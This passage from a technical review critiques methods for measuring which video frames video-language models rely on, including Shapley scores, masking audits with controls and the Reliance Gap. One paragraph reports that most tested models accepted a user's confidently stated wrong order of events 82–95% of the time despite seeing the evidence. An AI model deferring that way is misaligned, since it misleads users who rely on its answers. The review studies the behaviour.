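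The score depends on what replaces the occluded frame. A black frame removes the evidence but also adds something unusual. Repeating a neighbouring frame looks more natural, but replacing the frame at second 20 with the one at second 19 removes almost nothing. A frame from another video might support a wrong answer, for instance by showing a child putting on a coat.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unnatural inputs can reduce a model's accuracy. The image classifier ResNet-50 got 76.68% of ImageNet photographs right, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. They then trained new copies of the network on images altered in the same way, and these scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images,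 and the original network seems to have failed largely because it had not been trained on images like these.

The same effect can make a bad ranking look good. In an artificial dataset with 4 useful features out of 16, Hooker and colleagues removed the useless features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy still fell quickly, as if those features had mattered.

The RemOve-And-Retrain test involves retraining the model after each removal of input features. This is impractical for large video-language models, and the retrained model may use evidence that the original ignored. Accuracy may also stay high until every redundant feature is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) later found that the test favours blurry attributions.

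Shapley values are probably more vulnerable to unnatural inputs than leave-one-out scores, because most of the runs used to compute a Shapley value replace many frames at once instead of just one.

*MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) compared ways of replacing frames on two action classifiers, which assign each clip one action from a fixed list. It replaced a random group of frames in each video and measured how far the model's internal representations shifted. On UCF101, a dataset of everyday actions and sports, black frames shifted them about twice as far as repeating neighbouring frames (temporal freezing) did. On Something-Something v2, where people handle objects, black frames shifted them about a third farther. This favours temporal freezing, but a small shift does not prove that a replacement is good, because a replacement that left all the evidence in place would cause the smallest shift.

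### Frame scores for action classifiers

Price and Damen (2020) introduced Shapley scores for video frames in *Play Fair*. They trained small networks for sequences of one to eight frames and combined them into an action classifier that accepted any number of frames, so they could leave frames out instead of replacing them. For 16-frame clips, sampling less than 19% of the possible subsequences gave scores that had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact ones.

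Price and Damen found that, on average, four of the eight frames taken from each Something-Something v2 clip lowered the score of the correct action. The classifier kept its accuracy after they discarded the six lowest-scoring frames. But they had calculated the frame scores for the correct action, so the result shows only what an ideal frame selector could do when given the answer.

Wijayasingha objects that scores from a specially built model do not explain the original one. This objection matters to anyone who wants to explain an existing model. But Price and Damen also used the combined model to make the predictions, so their scores describe the model they tested.

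A second problem is that Shapley values split credit among similar frames. Suppose the model now receives eight frames from the bucket episode as well as second 35, and any one of the nine is enough. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.6/9, or about 0.07, so none looks important. Together, the eight bucket frames get 0.53, compared with 0.07 for second 35. If researchers treat the eight frames as a single player, the episode and second 35 get 0.3 each, even though the model has not changed.

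MoCKEFA groups frames automatically. It starts with two neighbouring frames and tests whether one can stand in for both. It then extends the group until the substitution weakens the model's prediction by more than a set threshold. Each group gets one keyframe and counts as one player in the Shapley calculation. With most thresholds, this reduced UCF101 clips to four or five keyframes.

To test the scores, Wijayasingha removed keyframes one by one and recorded the probability of the model's prediction. The table shows the average probability on Something-Something v2. If the scores are good, the probability stays high when the least important keyframes are removed first and falls quickly when the most important ones are removed first.

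| Scores used to order the removals | Least important first | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Shapley, single frames | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Shapley, groups | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Occlusion was barely better than a random order, as expected when frames can replace each other. The advantage of grouping is less certain, because the test removed whole groups and the group scores measure the effect of doing that, while Wijayasingha had to average the single-frame scores over each group. At most thresholds, reducing the videos to keyframes also changed the predicted action in about a tenth of them.

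### Frames, questions and answer options as players

*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) calculates Shapley values for video question answering in six models, all open. FrozenBiLM and InternVideo are older designs, and the other four have about 7 billion parameters. The paper uses 50 questions from EgoSchema and 60 each from MVBench, HD-EPIC (first-person kitchen videos) and LVBench (videos about an hour long). Even with so few questions, the calculations took about 7,200 GPU hours.

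The team treated each frame, word, number and punctuation mark as a player. They removed frames by making them black and words by replacing them with spaces. The reward was the model's raw score for the letter of the correct option, and they estimated the Shapley values from 5,000 subsets of players (coalitions).

Two measures summarise the results. Modality contribution is the sum of the absolute Shapley values for all the frames, all the question words or all the option words, divided by the total across the three groups. Per-feature contribution is the average absolute value within each group, scaled so that the three averages add up to 1. The table shows the results for EgoSchema.

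| Model | Frames | Video, total | Question, total | Options, total | Video, per feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 20% |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 36% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 56% |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 72% |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 48% |
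| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 70% |

The answer options had the largest total in all six models. This fits the attention-blocking results, in which most of the text information that reached the answer came from the options.

Pollard and Wray also conclude that models undervalue frames compared with text, but the per-feature scores are weak evidence for this. VideoLLaMA3's frames received 30% of the total credit and the question received 14%. But the frames' share was split among 180 frames, about 0.17% each, while the question's share was split among an average of 24 words, about 0.6% each. Sampling twice as many near-identical frames would roughly halve the score per frame without changing how the model uses the video. VideoLLaMA3 has a lower per-feature score for video than VideoLLaMA2 but a much higher total video score.

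The totals may have the opposite bias. Because they use absolute values, random errors in the estimates add up instead of cancelling out, and more frames mean more errors. On EgoSchema, VideoLLaMA3 had about 313 players. If the sampling method adds players one at a time, 5,000 coalitions cover only about 16 orderings of the players. Pollard and Wray chose 5,000 by checking when the estimates for FrozenBiLM stabilised, but that model had only 10 frames.

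### Do the scores pick out relevant frames?

In one HD-EPIC example, the correct answer involved the Jack of Spades, but none of VideoLLaMA3's 16 highest-scoring frames showed the card. The input included a frame that showed it, but that frame's Shapley value was close to zero. Pollard and Wray take this as further evidence that relevant frames do not necessarily guide the model. Redundancy is unlikely to explain the low value, because Shapley values split credit among interchangeable frames. But this is a single example, and the estimate may be inaccurate. If the model got the question wrong, it may have failed to detect the card.

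Pollard and Wray also asked Gemini to rank the frames by their importance to each question. The correlation between its rankings and the Shapley rankings was usually close to zero. The comparison tests plausibility, because Gemini judged which frames ought to matter, and nobody checked how well it can rank 180 frames. The low correlation therefore does not show that the models used the wrong frames.

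A better check is to mask frames according to their scores. When Pollard and Wray masked every frame with a positive score, LLaVA-Video's accuracy on EgoSchema fell by 26 points, the same as when they masked the whole video. VideoLLaMA3's accuracy fell by only 6 points, compared with 26 when they masked the whole video. On MVBench, it fell by 2 points with the positive-score frames masked and by 33 with the whole video masked. The frames with positive scores therefore left out much of what VideoLLaMA3 could use, either because the score estimates were poor or because the other frames could make up for the masked ones.

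Masking the frames with negative scores raised VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 7 to 15 points across the four datasets. As in Play Fair, the scores were calculated using the correct answer, so the gain is not available in normal use.

### Removing the question or adding options

Pollard and Wray also masked the whole video, the whole question or all the options. The table gives the resulting accuracy for the two strongest models.

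| | Full input | No video | No question | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video, EgoSchema | 72% | 46% | 76% | 14% |
| LLaVA-Video, HD-EPIC | 35% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| LLaVA-Video, MVBench | 65% | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| LLaVA-Video, LVBench | 42% | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| VideoLLaMA3, EgoSchema | 70% | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| VideoLLaMA3, HD-EPIC | 35% | 30% | 28% | 12% |
| VideoLLaMA3, MVBench | 65% | 32% | 57% | 25% |
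| VideoLLaMA3, LVBench | 48% | 28% | 40% | 30% |

Removing the question often had little effect on accuracy, which did not fall in 10 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset and fell by at most 13 points in the others. Each question accounts for about 2 points, so many of these changes amount to only a few questions. Still, the models could often choose the option that best matched the video without seeing the question. A frame can then get a high score because it matches the wording of an option, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

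The team then added 5 to 20 wrong options taken from other questions. The options' contribution per feature fell, while the contributions of the video and the question rose. Some of this change is again arithmetic, because the credit was now divided among more option words.

The accuracy figures are more informative. On EgoSchema, VideoLLaMA3 scored 66–74% with the extra options, about the same as before. Without the video, adding the options lowered its score from 44% to 16–32%. The extra options therefore made guessing harder but hardly affected the model when it had the video. This pattern did not hold on LVBench, where removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's score by 20 points with the original options and by 15 points with 10 more.

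### Removing frames by changing the sampling

Researchers can avoid masks by changing which frames the model receives. In *Caved or Convinced*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted two short action clips into a longer background video and asked which action came first. They tested nine open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, usually with 16 frames. By shifting the sampling times, they could place one frame in each action or make all the frames miss both.

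When the frames captured both actions, five of the models got 73–83% of the questions right. The other four, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, were at or close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the frames missed both actions, every model necessarily scored 50%, because each video had a twin with the two actions swapped, and the twins were identical without the action frames.

The same applies to a second test, in which replacing the two action frames with background reduced all five of the better models to 50%. In a matched control, replacing two background frames left those models at 74–83%, so their success depended on the action frames and not just on having an unaltered input. No other frame showed either action, so this test also avoids the redundancy found in ordinary videos.

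The prompt changed how much the two action frames mattered. When the user confidently stated the wrong order of the actions, four of the five models agreed 82–95% of the time, even though they had both frames. The fifth, InternVL3-8B, accepted only 26% of the false claims but 77% of the true ones. A frame score therefore applies only to the prompt used to calculate it.

Extra frames can also lower accuracy even when they contain nothing misleading. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy fell from about 76% with 16 frames to about 53% with 24 frames from a longer video, even though both actions were still in the input. Some negative Shapley values may have the same cause, since adding any frame reduces the useful frames' share of the input.

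*Moment-Video* provides similar evidence from events in the original videos, and it includes newer and proprietary models. When Liu and colleagues raised the sampling rate from one frame per second to five, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 26.9% to 38.3%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose only from 24.1% to 24.8%. They also doubled the maximum number of frames for models that take separate frames. On short videos where this limit made no difference, going from one to eight frames per second raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-30B's by 2.5. The gains suggest that some models used the added frames, but they don't show which frames those models used.

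Two CLIP-based methods that select frames by their relevance to the question captured 559–567 of the 609 necessary events, while evenly spaced frames captured 582. Neither method consistently improved accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also removed the frames that showed the necessary events. This lowered Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 25.3% to 14.7% and InternVL3.5-30B's from 20.7% to 13.0%, in addition to the drop already described for Qwen3.6-27B. They compared these drops with the effect of shuffling the frames, but not with that of removing the same number of other frames, so it is unclear how much of each drop came from losing the events.

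## Masking the evidence against masking other frames

That test lacked a matched control, in which the same edit is made to an equal number of other frames. Some papers call this a placebo. Jin and colleagues designed an audit for models that answer with a time interval and based it on this kind of control.

### Two faults in simpler tests

Most earlier tests mask the evidence and let the model answer again. Suppose a model places "another person is fixing a doorknob" at 13 to 24 seconds, then at 2 to 10 seconds after the doorknob frames are blacked out. The answer may have changed because the model lost its evidence, or because it gave both intervals almost the same probability from the start, in which case any small edit could have changed its answer. The interval can also stay the same even though the model has become much less confident in it.

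The other fault is that a model may do worse whenever anything is removed, as Hooker and colleagues showed for image classifiers. It can then seem to depend on the event when it is only reacting to the edit.

Jin and colleagues deal with the first fault by scoring one fixed answer throughout and the second by subtracting the control's effect.

### The audit step by step

For the doorknob query, the annotated interval runs from 13.2 to 23.7 seconds. The models receive two frames per second, so about 21 frames show the event. The audit then has four steps:

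1. Give the model the video, the query and the annotated interval, as if it had already written that interval, and read off the probability of each token.
2. Black out the 21 event frames and score the same interval again.
3. Black out 21 random frames outside the event and score it once more. Repeat this with three random draws and average the results.
4. Do all of this for the trained model and for the base model it was trained from.

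Let ℓ(x) be the log-probability of the annotated interval given video x, averaged over the interval's tokens. Let x_E be the video with the event frames masked, and x_O the video with other frames masked. Then:

evidence drop: d_E = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_E)

control drop: d_O = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x_O)

difference: ψ = d_E − d_O

change due to training: Γ = average of (ψ of the trained model − ψ of the base model)

The evidence drop is DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness score, but computed with log-probabilities and for the annotated answer instead of the model's own. The term ℓ(x) cancels out of ψ, so a model cannot raise ψ just by becoming more confident about the unedited video. The average in Γ covers only questions that both models get right.

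The unit is nats per token. Nats use the natural logarithm, so a fall of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by e, or about 2.72. These answers are about 18 tokens long, including the tags around the timestamps, so small values per token add up over an answer. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after ordinary fine-tuning on annotated intervals.

| | Evidence drop | Control drop | Difference (ψ) |
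|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

For the base model, masking the event lowers the log-probability of the whole answer by 0.12 × 18 ≈ 2.2 nats, which makes the annotated interval about nine times less likely. The control drop is negative because masking other frames made the interval slightly more likely. The two drops differ by 0.19 × 18 ≈ 3.4 nats, a factor of about 30. Training changes this difference by 0.10 − 0.19 = −0.09 nats per token, so the fine-tuned model depends, if anything, slightly less on the event.

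### How large a change counts

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on all 3,720 Charades-STA test questions and likelihoods on the first 200. Each comparison below includes only the questions from those 200 that both models answered correctly, which number between 101 and 112 depending on the comparison.

Repeated training runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models, so some difference in ψ will appear by chance. To find out how much, the team audited two pairs of repeated runs against each other, using models trained to depend on the evidence. The 95% intervals for Γ extended at most 0.23 from zero. The team calls this limit the audit's resolution and counts only larger changes as effects.

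That is a coarse threshold. The base model's ψ is only 0.18 to 0.23, so training could almost double a model's dependence on the event without passing the threshold. However, most estimates for accuracy-trained models are much more precise than the threshold suggests.

### What accuracy training added

The table gives results for six models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Jin and colleagues trained the first three, and other groups released the last three. The "clean-video preference" model learned to favour an intact video over one with random frames corrupted. The last column shows how much more often a model's interval followed an event to a new place in the video.

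| Model | Accuracy gain (points) | Γ (nats per token) | Gain in following moved events (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.4 | −0.09 | 7.0 |
| IoU reward | 13.6 | 0.00 | 8.7 |
| Clean-video preference | 8.8 | −0.03 | 5.1 |
| TimeZero | 19.8 | −0.08 | 16.2 |
| Time-R1 | 12.2 | +0.02 | 15.3 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 20.1 | +0.05 | 20.8 |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 20 points, but no model's dependence on the event rose by more than the resolution. Replacing the frames with ones from another video, instead of blacking them out, gave the same result. The result also held in a re-audit of every model in the table except VideoChat-R1, using 600 further questions from other videos.

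The 95% intervals for VideoChat-R1 (0.02 to 0.09) and for Time-R1 on the 600 new questions (0.03 to 0.06) both exclude zero, so "no increase" would be slightly too strong. But those intervals reflect only the choice of questions. Two runs of the IoU-reward recipe gave +0.04 and −0.07 on the same 600 questions, so increases of this size could come from chance differences between training runs.

The fine-tuned model's small decrease is not very meaningful either. Almost all of it came from the tags around the answer rather than the timestamps. After fine-tuning, the event's frames apparently mattered less to whether the model gave an interval at all, but its choice of times depended on them about as much as before.

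This evidence is incomplete because Γ leaves out the questions that only the trained model gets right, which are the ones that raise its accuracy. Jin and colleagues therefore compared ψ on these newly correct questions with the base model's ψ on its own correct answers. For the four models they checked, the difference was between −0.08 and +0.03. This result agrees with the main comparison but is weaker evidence, because each model had only 23 to 39 newly correct questions.

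They also ruled out a mismatch in frame rate as the explanation. They had trained the IoU-reward model in the table on 16 frames per video, while the audit used two frames per second. When they trained it at the audit's rate, it gained about 16 points, but its Γ stayed within about 0.07 of zero.

### Enough is not the same as needed

Jin and colleagues tested whether an event's frames are enough to determine where the model places its answer by swapping them with an equally long block from elsewhere in the video. They then ran the model again and checked whether its interval had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the event's new position.

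The three public models followed the event 15 to 21 points more often than the base model did. For the three models the team trained, the gains were smaller and their 95% intervals included zero.

The public models follow an event's frames more often but don't depend on them more. This is possible because the two tests give the model different evidence. When the doorknob frames move to the start of the video, they are still visible and can draw the interval towards them. When they are black, the model has to use other cues, such as the person walking up to the door beforehand or the usual position of events in this dataset. Training can improve a model's response to the frames it sees without making it less confident when they are missing.

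The tests also measure different things, since one uses new answers and the other the likelihood of a fixed answer. Jin and colleagues therefore masked the event and let the models answer again on 1,000 questions. They calculated the share of correct intervals lost to the event mask, relative to the control:

evidence share = 1 − (accuracy with the event masked) / (accuracy with other frames masked)

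This share was 1.3 points higher than the base model's for TimeZero, 4.4 points lower for Time-R1 and 8.2 points higher for VideoChat-R1. All three 95% intervals for these differences include zero, but VideoChat-R1's runs from −0.2 to 17.7 points, so a real increase is quite possible.

Fine-tuning lowered the share by 14.7 points, partly because the fine-tuned model guessed more. With the event masked, the base model gave no interval for about 15% of the questions it had answered correctly under the control, while the fine-tuned model always gave one. Some of those guesses will have been right, an ambiguity that scoring a fixed answer avoids.

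### The base model already used the event

This doesn't mean that the models ignore the event. On the same 1,000 questions, the base model's accuracy was 48.9% with the original video, 54.3% with other frames masked and 17.0% with the event masked. Its evidence share was therefore 1 − 17.0/54.3, or 69%. Masking the event reduced its accuracy by 65% relative to the original video.

Some of the remaining correct answers may also have been guesses based on where in a video events usually occur. The base model therefore needed to see the event for most of its correct intervals, and accuracy training added little or nothing to this dependence.

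The newly correct answers also depended on the event. Of the 181 correct answers the IoU-reward model gained, 88% stayed correct when other frames were masked, but only 24% did when the event was masked. These answers add to the number that depend on the event, but they depend on it no more than the base model's correct answers did.

### What the audit can miss

The audit defines the evidence as whatever lies inside the annotators' interval, so the choice of interval can change the result. Jin and colleagues also audited TimeLens-8B against Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was trained from. Γ was −0.16 with the original Charades-STA intervals and +0.01 with the TimeLens team's intervals. The apparent decrease may therefore reflect the choice of interval more than the model's use of the event.

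Frames just outside the interval may also carry evidence. To check this, the team masked a stretch as long as the event, immediately before or after it. The base model's ψ was +0.01 for the stretch before and −0.07 for the stretch after, compared with +0.18 for the event itself. So the neighbouring frames were not needed while the event was visible, but they could still substitute for it when it is masked, just as the full bucket can substitute for the refilling in the garden video. Testing this would require masking the event and its neighbours together. In the closest check, the team widened the mask by a tenth of the event's length at each end, and the fine-tuned model's Γ was almost unchanged at −0.10.

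The mask may also reveal the answer. The black block starts and ends exactly where the annotated interval does, so a model could stay confident in that interval without seeing the event. If training made models better at using this hint, that improvement could hide a real increase in their dependence on the event. The control also gives a hint, because the event is the only stretch certain to be left intact. This may be why the base model did better with other frames masked than with the original video. When the team replaced the event with a still of the frame before it, which leaves no black block, the fine-tuned model's Γ was −0.03. The team does not report this check for the public models.

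Scoring a fixed answer also means the models do not answer in their usual way. TimeZero and Time-R1 normally write out their reasoning first, but the audit places the interval directly after the question. This is less of a concern because the models did reason first in the 1,000-question test, and the results were similar.

The audit needs token probabilities for a given answer, which many proprietary systems do not provide. All the audited models are open, and nearly all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The one larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had a ψ of 0.18 without further training, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version.

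### Versions for ordinary questions

To apply the same idea to a question such as "What does the girl do after the dog knocks over the bucket?", researchers need to be able to read the probability the model assigns to an answer, know where the evidence is in the video, and make an edit elsewhere as large as the one to the evidence. They also need questions whose answers can't be worked out from the wording or the rest of the video.

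The method also applies to evidence other than time intervals. Jin and colleagues used it on SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks, masking pages instead of frames. Masking the pages with the evidence lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 2.00 nats per token for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Masking the same number of other pages lowered it by 0.00 and 0.06. These figures can't be compared with those for video because the answers consist of different kinds of tokens.

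*Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* reports a simpler check that includes a proprietary model. On 200 questions, the check pixelated either the objects annotators had marked as evidence or other regions chosen at random.

| | Original video | Other regions pixelated | Evidence pixelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.3% | 76.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 73.7% | 58.3% |

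Masking the marked evidence lowered both models' scores by about 15 points more than masking random regions did. This is good evidence that the marked objects mattered, although the random regions may be smaller or less central. The check uses only the models' new answers, so it cannot measure changes in confidence. It also tests the evidence that annotators marked rather than anything the models cited.

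Shu, De Min and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?*, tested the interval that the model itself cites. They delete that interval, and separately three random blocks of the same length, and record the probability p of the model's original answer after each deletion. Their score, the Reliance Gap (ReGAP), uses logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

c = logit(average p after the random deletions) − logit(p after deleting the cited interval)

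ReGAP = average of c / average size of logit(p) with the full video

Suppose the hose option in the garden question has a probability of 0.90 with the full video, 0.88 after random deletions and 0.35 without the cited seconds. Then c is 1.99 − (−0.62) = 2.61. If the model's average confidence corresponds to a logit of 2.2, this question contributes about 1.2. If the model can use the full bucket at second 35 instead, and the probability without the cited seconds falls only to 0.86, the question contributes about 0.08. A contribution of zero means that removing the cited interval mattered no more than removing random frames.

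After each deletion, the model writes its whole output again, and the researchers then measure the probability of the original option. The option being scored stays the same, but the reasoning before it can change, so some of the chance variation that Jin and colleagues removed comes back.

Shu and colleagues first showed why existing benchmarks are poorly suited to this test. When they removed the annotated moment from NExT-GQA videos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still correctly answered 90.8% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 97.3% after a random deletion. They therefore built ReliaNeedle, which inserts a short action clip into each of 725 unrelated videos and asks a question that only the clip can answer. Without the clip, the same model's accuracy fell below 30%, compared with 25% for guessing.

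They then tested ten open models trained to cite intervals. Five answer in one pass, and the other five re-watch parts of the video. Nine of the ten had a lower ReGAP than their base models. The table shows the one-pass models, all built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A "hit" is a cited interval whose IoU with the inserted clip is at least 0.3.

| Model | Correct answers | Hits | ReGAP, all | ReGAP, hits | ReGAP, misses |
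|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 61.7% | 47.1% | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 52.6% | 46.8% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Open-o3-Video | 66.8% | 42.9% | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1% | 17.5% | −0.01 | 0.38 | −0.10 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that the trained models rely less on their cited intervals, even when those intervals are correct. The scores for hits are hard to interpret this way, because the clip holds the only evidence and a model that reliably answers these questions must be using it. But a hit may cover only a third of the clip, and deleting the cited interval would leave the rest. The score also counts wrong answers, and it divides by confidence, so a very confident model needs a larger drop to get the same score.

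The team's method of extracting intervals may also favour the base model. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they used everything from the earliest time in its output to the latest. For Video-Thinker, they used only the first interval, and for VisionCoach and Open-o3-Video, they used a window of 10 seconds on either side of the first timestamp. A long interval can contain the whole clip and still count as a miss because its IoU is low. Deleting such an interval would remove all the evidence, which could explain part of the base model's 0.30 on misses.

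Both studies include VideoChat-R1. Its dependence is slightly higher than its base model's in Jin and colleagues' audit and lower than its base model's here. The results are compatible because one test masks the moment that annotators marked, while the other deletes the moment that the model cited.

The scores were much lower on Video-Oasis, which draws its questions from 14 existing benchmarks and removes those that models can solve without the video or the order of its frames. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a ReGAP of 0.09 and VideoChat-R1.5 had 0.08, so deleting the cited interval hurt their performance little more than deleting a random one. Because the location of the evidence is unknown, the test cannot show whether the models cited the wrong moment or a useful one that other frames could replace.

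## Timestamps cited in reasoning and frames fetched by agents

The Reliance Gap measures whether an answer depends on the frames a model cites. It does not measure whether the citation itself affected the answer, which depends partly on when the model made the citation.

| Kind of citation | Could the citation have influenced the answer? | Could the cited frames have done so? |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp written in the reasoning before the answer | Yes, because the model generates the answer with the timestamp in its context | Yes, with or without the timestamp |
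| Timestamp added after the answer | No | Yes, if they were in the input |
| Frames that an agent fetched | Yes, because the request determines what the agent sees next | Yes, if the agent fetched them before it answered |

A timestamp that a model adds after choosing its answer can still be faithful. If the model answers "the hose" because of the footage at second 20 and then cites second 20, the citation is correct even though it had no effect on the answer.

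Conversely, a timestamp written before the answer may have had no effect on it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open text models of 7 to 32 billion parameters often settled on an answer internally before their written reasoning reached it, and then kept reasoning. But written reasoning can also change an answer for the worse. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) describes video models that reason logically from details that are not in the video and so reach a wrong answer.

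### Citing a segment before giving the times

*Foresee-to-Ground* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains open models to pick a segment before they write exact times. The main system uses Qwen3-VL-8B. An added network divides the video into eight candidate segments without access to the query. Each candidate has an ID, rough start and end times, and four tokens that summarise its frames. The language model receives these along with the ordinary video tokens, then writes one ID, followed by the exact interval and the answer. In training, the correct ID belongs to the candidate that overlaps most with the annotated interval.

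On ActivityNet Captions, a localisation benchmark, this raised mean IoU to 45.7%, compared with 40.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. A version trained without the ID step scored 41.1%, and one that kept the IDs and rough times but not the visual summaries scored 41.5%.

Learning to cite a segment therefore helps the model find events. But the comparison is between separately trained models, so it doesn't show that one model's interval depends on the ID it has just written. The other seven candidates and the whole video remain in the input, and the model need not use the segment it cited. Replacing the ID with another candidate's and checking whether the interval and answer change to match would test this.

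Zheng and colleagues call the system's predictions verifiable, and they are in the sense that a user can watch the cited segment. The training improved the system's citations but not its answers on Video-MME, where accuracy went from 71.4% to 70.9%.

### Asking for evidence along with the answer

*Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* asks general models for an answer, time segments and descriptions of the relevant objects in a single output. A separate model turns the descriptions into outlines of the objects. In the multiple-choice version, models choose the answer, the time segment and the object in three independent questions, so the choice of evidence cannot have influenced the answer.

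The table shows the share of correct choices in that version. Guessing would give 20% for answers and 25% for each kind of evidence.

| | Answer | Time segment | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% | 70.9% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81.2% | 50.7% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 78.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.8% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.7% | 27.1% | 46.2% |

The proprietary models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about equally well but had opposite strengths in choosing evidence. When they wrote their own timestamps for a different set of videos, o3 had a slightly higher mean IoU (30.6% against 27.2%). A low evidence score may therefore reflect how the researchers asked for the evidence as well as what the model saw or used.

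The paper also describes an automatically built training set of 160,000 examples. For videos that already had questions, Qwen3-VL-235B listed the objects needed for the answer, gave a time when each was visible, and answered the question itself. The team kept an example if that answer was correct, and allowed up to five attempts. Other steps added time segments and tracked each object's outline.

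This filter cannot show that the listed objects were necessary, because the model had the whole video and could have answered correctly without them. The labels record what a large model identified as evidence. Training the 7-billion-parameter model UniPixel on these labels raised its score for time segments, the average of IoU and IoP, from 1.9 to 29.1, but its answer accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 76.0%. UniPixel could barely report times before this training, so much of the improvement in its time-segment score may come from learning to do so.

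### Checking each step of the reasoning

A model's reasoning can also mention objects and events without giving a timestamp. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, check these claims with object detectors, trackers and action recognisers. Their Step Grounding Rate (SGR) for an output with N steps is:

SGR = (1/N) × the sum over steps of (verified claims in the step / all claims in the step)

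Suppose one step says that the dog knocks over the bucket, which is true, and that the girl wears a red hat, which is false. That step scores 0.5. If the next step correctly says that she picks up a hose, it scores 1, and the SGR for the two steps is 0.75. By default, the SGR excludes steps that the software cannot check, about 14% of the total.

Rahman and colleagues tested eight models, from the 151-million-parameter CLIP-ViL to GPT-4o, all since replaced by newer models. They used three benchmarks: STAR (questions about short videos), R2R (following instructions to navigate a building) and TEACh (following instructions to do household jobs). Models with a higher SGR lost less accuracy on unfamiliar objects, buildings or tasks, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers call this relationship a "behavioral law" and say that neither model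 size nor ordinary accuracy explains it.

The published scores give little support for that independence. The table shows correlations calculated from those scores across the eight models. "Robustness" means a smaller loss of accuracy on the unfamiliar test.

| | SGR and ordinary accuracy | SGR and robustness | Ordinary accuracy and robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| R2R | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
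| TEACh | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Within each benchmark, SGR ranks the models almost exactly as accuracy does, and accuracy predicts robustness about as well as SGR does. The simplest explanation is that stronger models are better at describing videos, answering questions and handling unfamiliar material. These correlations are higher than the 0.81 to 0.85 the paper reports for the individual benchmarks, so the analysis does not match the published scores.

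According to the paper, whenever two models' accuracies are within one percentage point of each other, the one with the higher SGR loses 4–7% less on the unfamiliar test. InternVL2-7B and Video-LLaVA are that close on all three benchmarks, but InternVL2-7B loses slightly more accuracy on each one, even though it has the higher SGR on all three.

A model could get a perfect SGR without using its written observations. It could describe the hose correctly and still choose the answer from the wording of the options. The paper's video edits are better evidence of what the answers depend on. Hiding task-relevant objects lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on STAR by 22.1 points, while irrelevant edits lowered it by 2.6 points. The answers therefore depended on the relevant objects, but the researchers chose those objects rather than taking them from the model's reasoning.

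### Removing what the model cited

Shu and colleagues' ReGAP comes close to directly testing whether models use the frames they cite, because it keeps the scored answer fixed and compares deleting the cited frames with deleting the same number of other frames. The table gives their results for the five models that re-watch parts of the video before answering, alongside the two base models. Open-o3-Video-v2 builds on Qwen3-VL-4B and the others on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

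| Model | Correct answers | Citations that hit the inserted clip | ReGAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 46.0% | 0.60 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3% | 64.7% | 0.61 |
| LOVE-R1 | 58.5% | 67.1% | 0.49 |
| Conan | 60.0% | 19.6% | 0.24 |
| VideoZoomer | 64.3% | 7.7% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 57.4% | 55.5% | 0.71 |
| Open-o3-Video-v2 | 65.5% | 77.4% | 0.60 |

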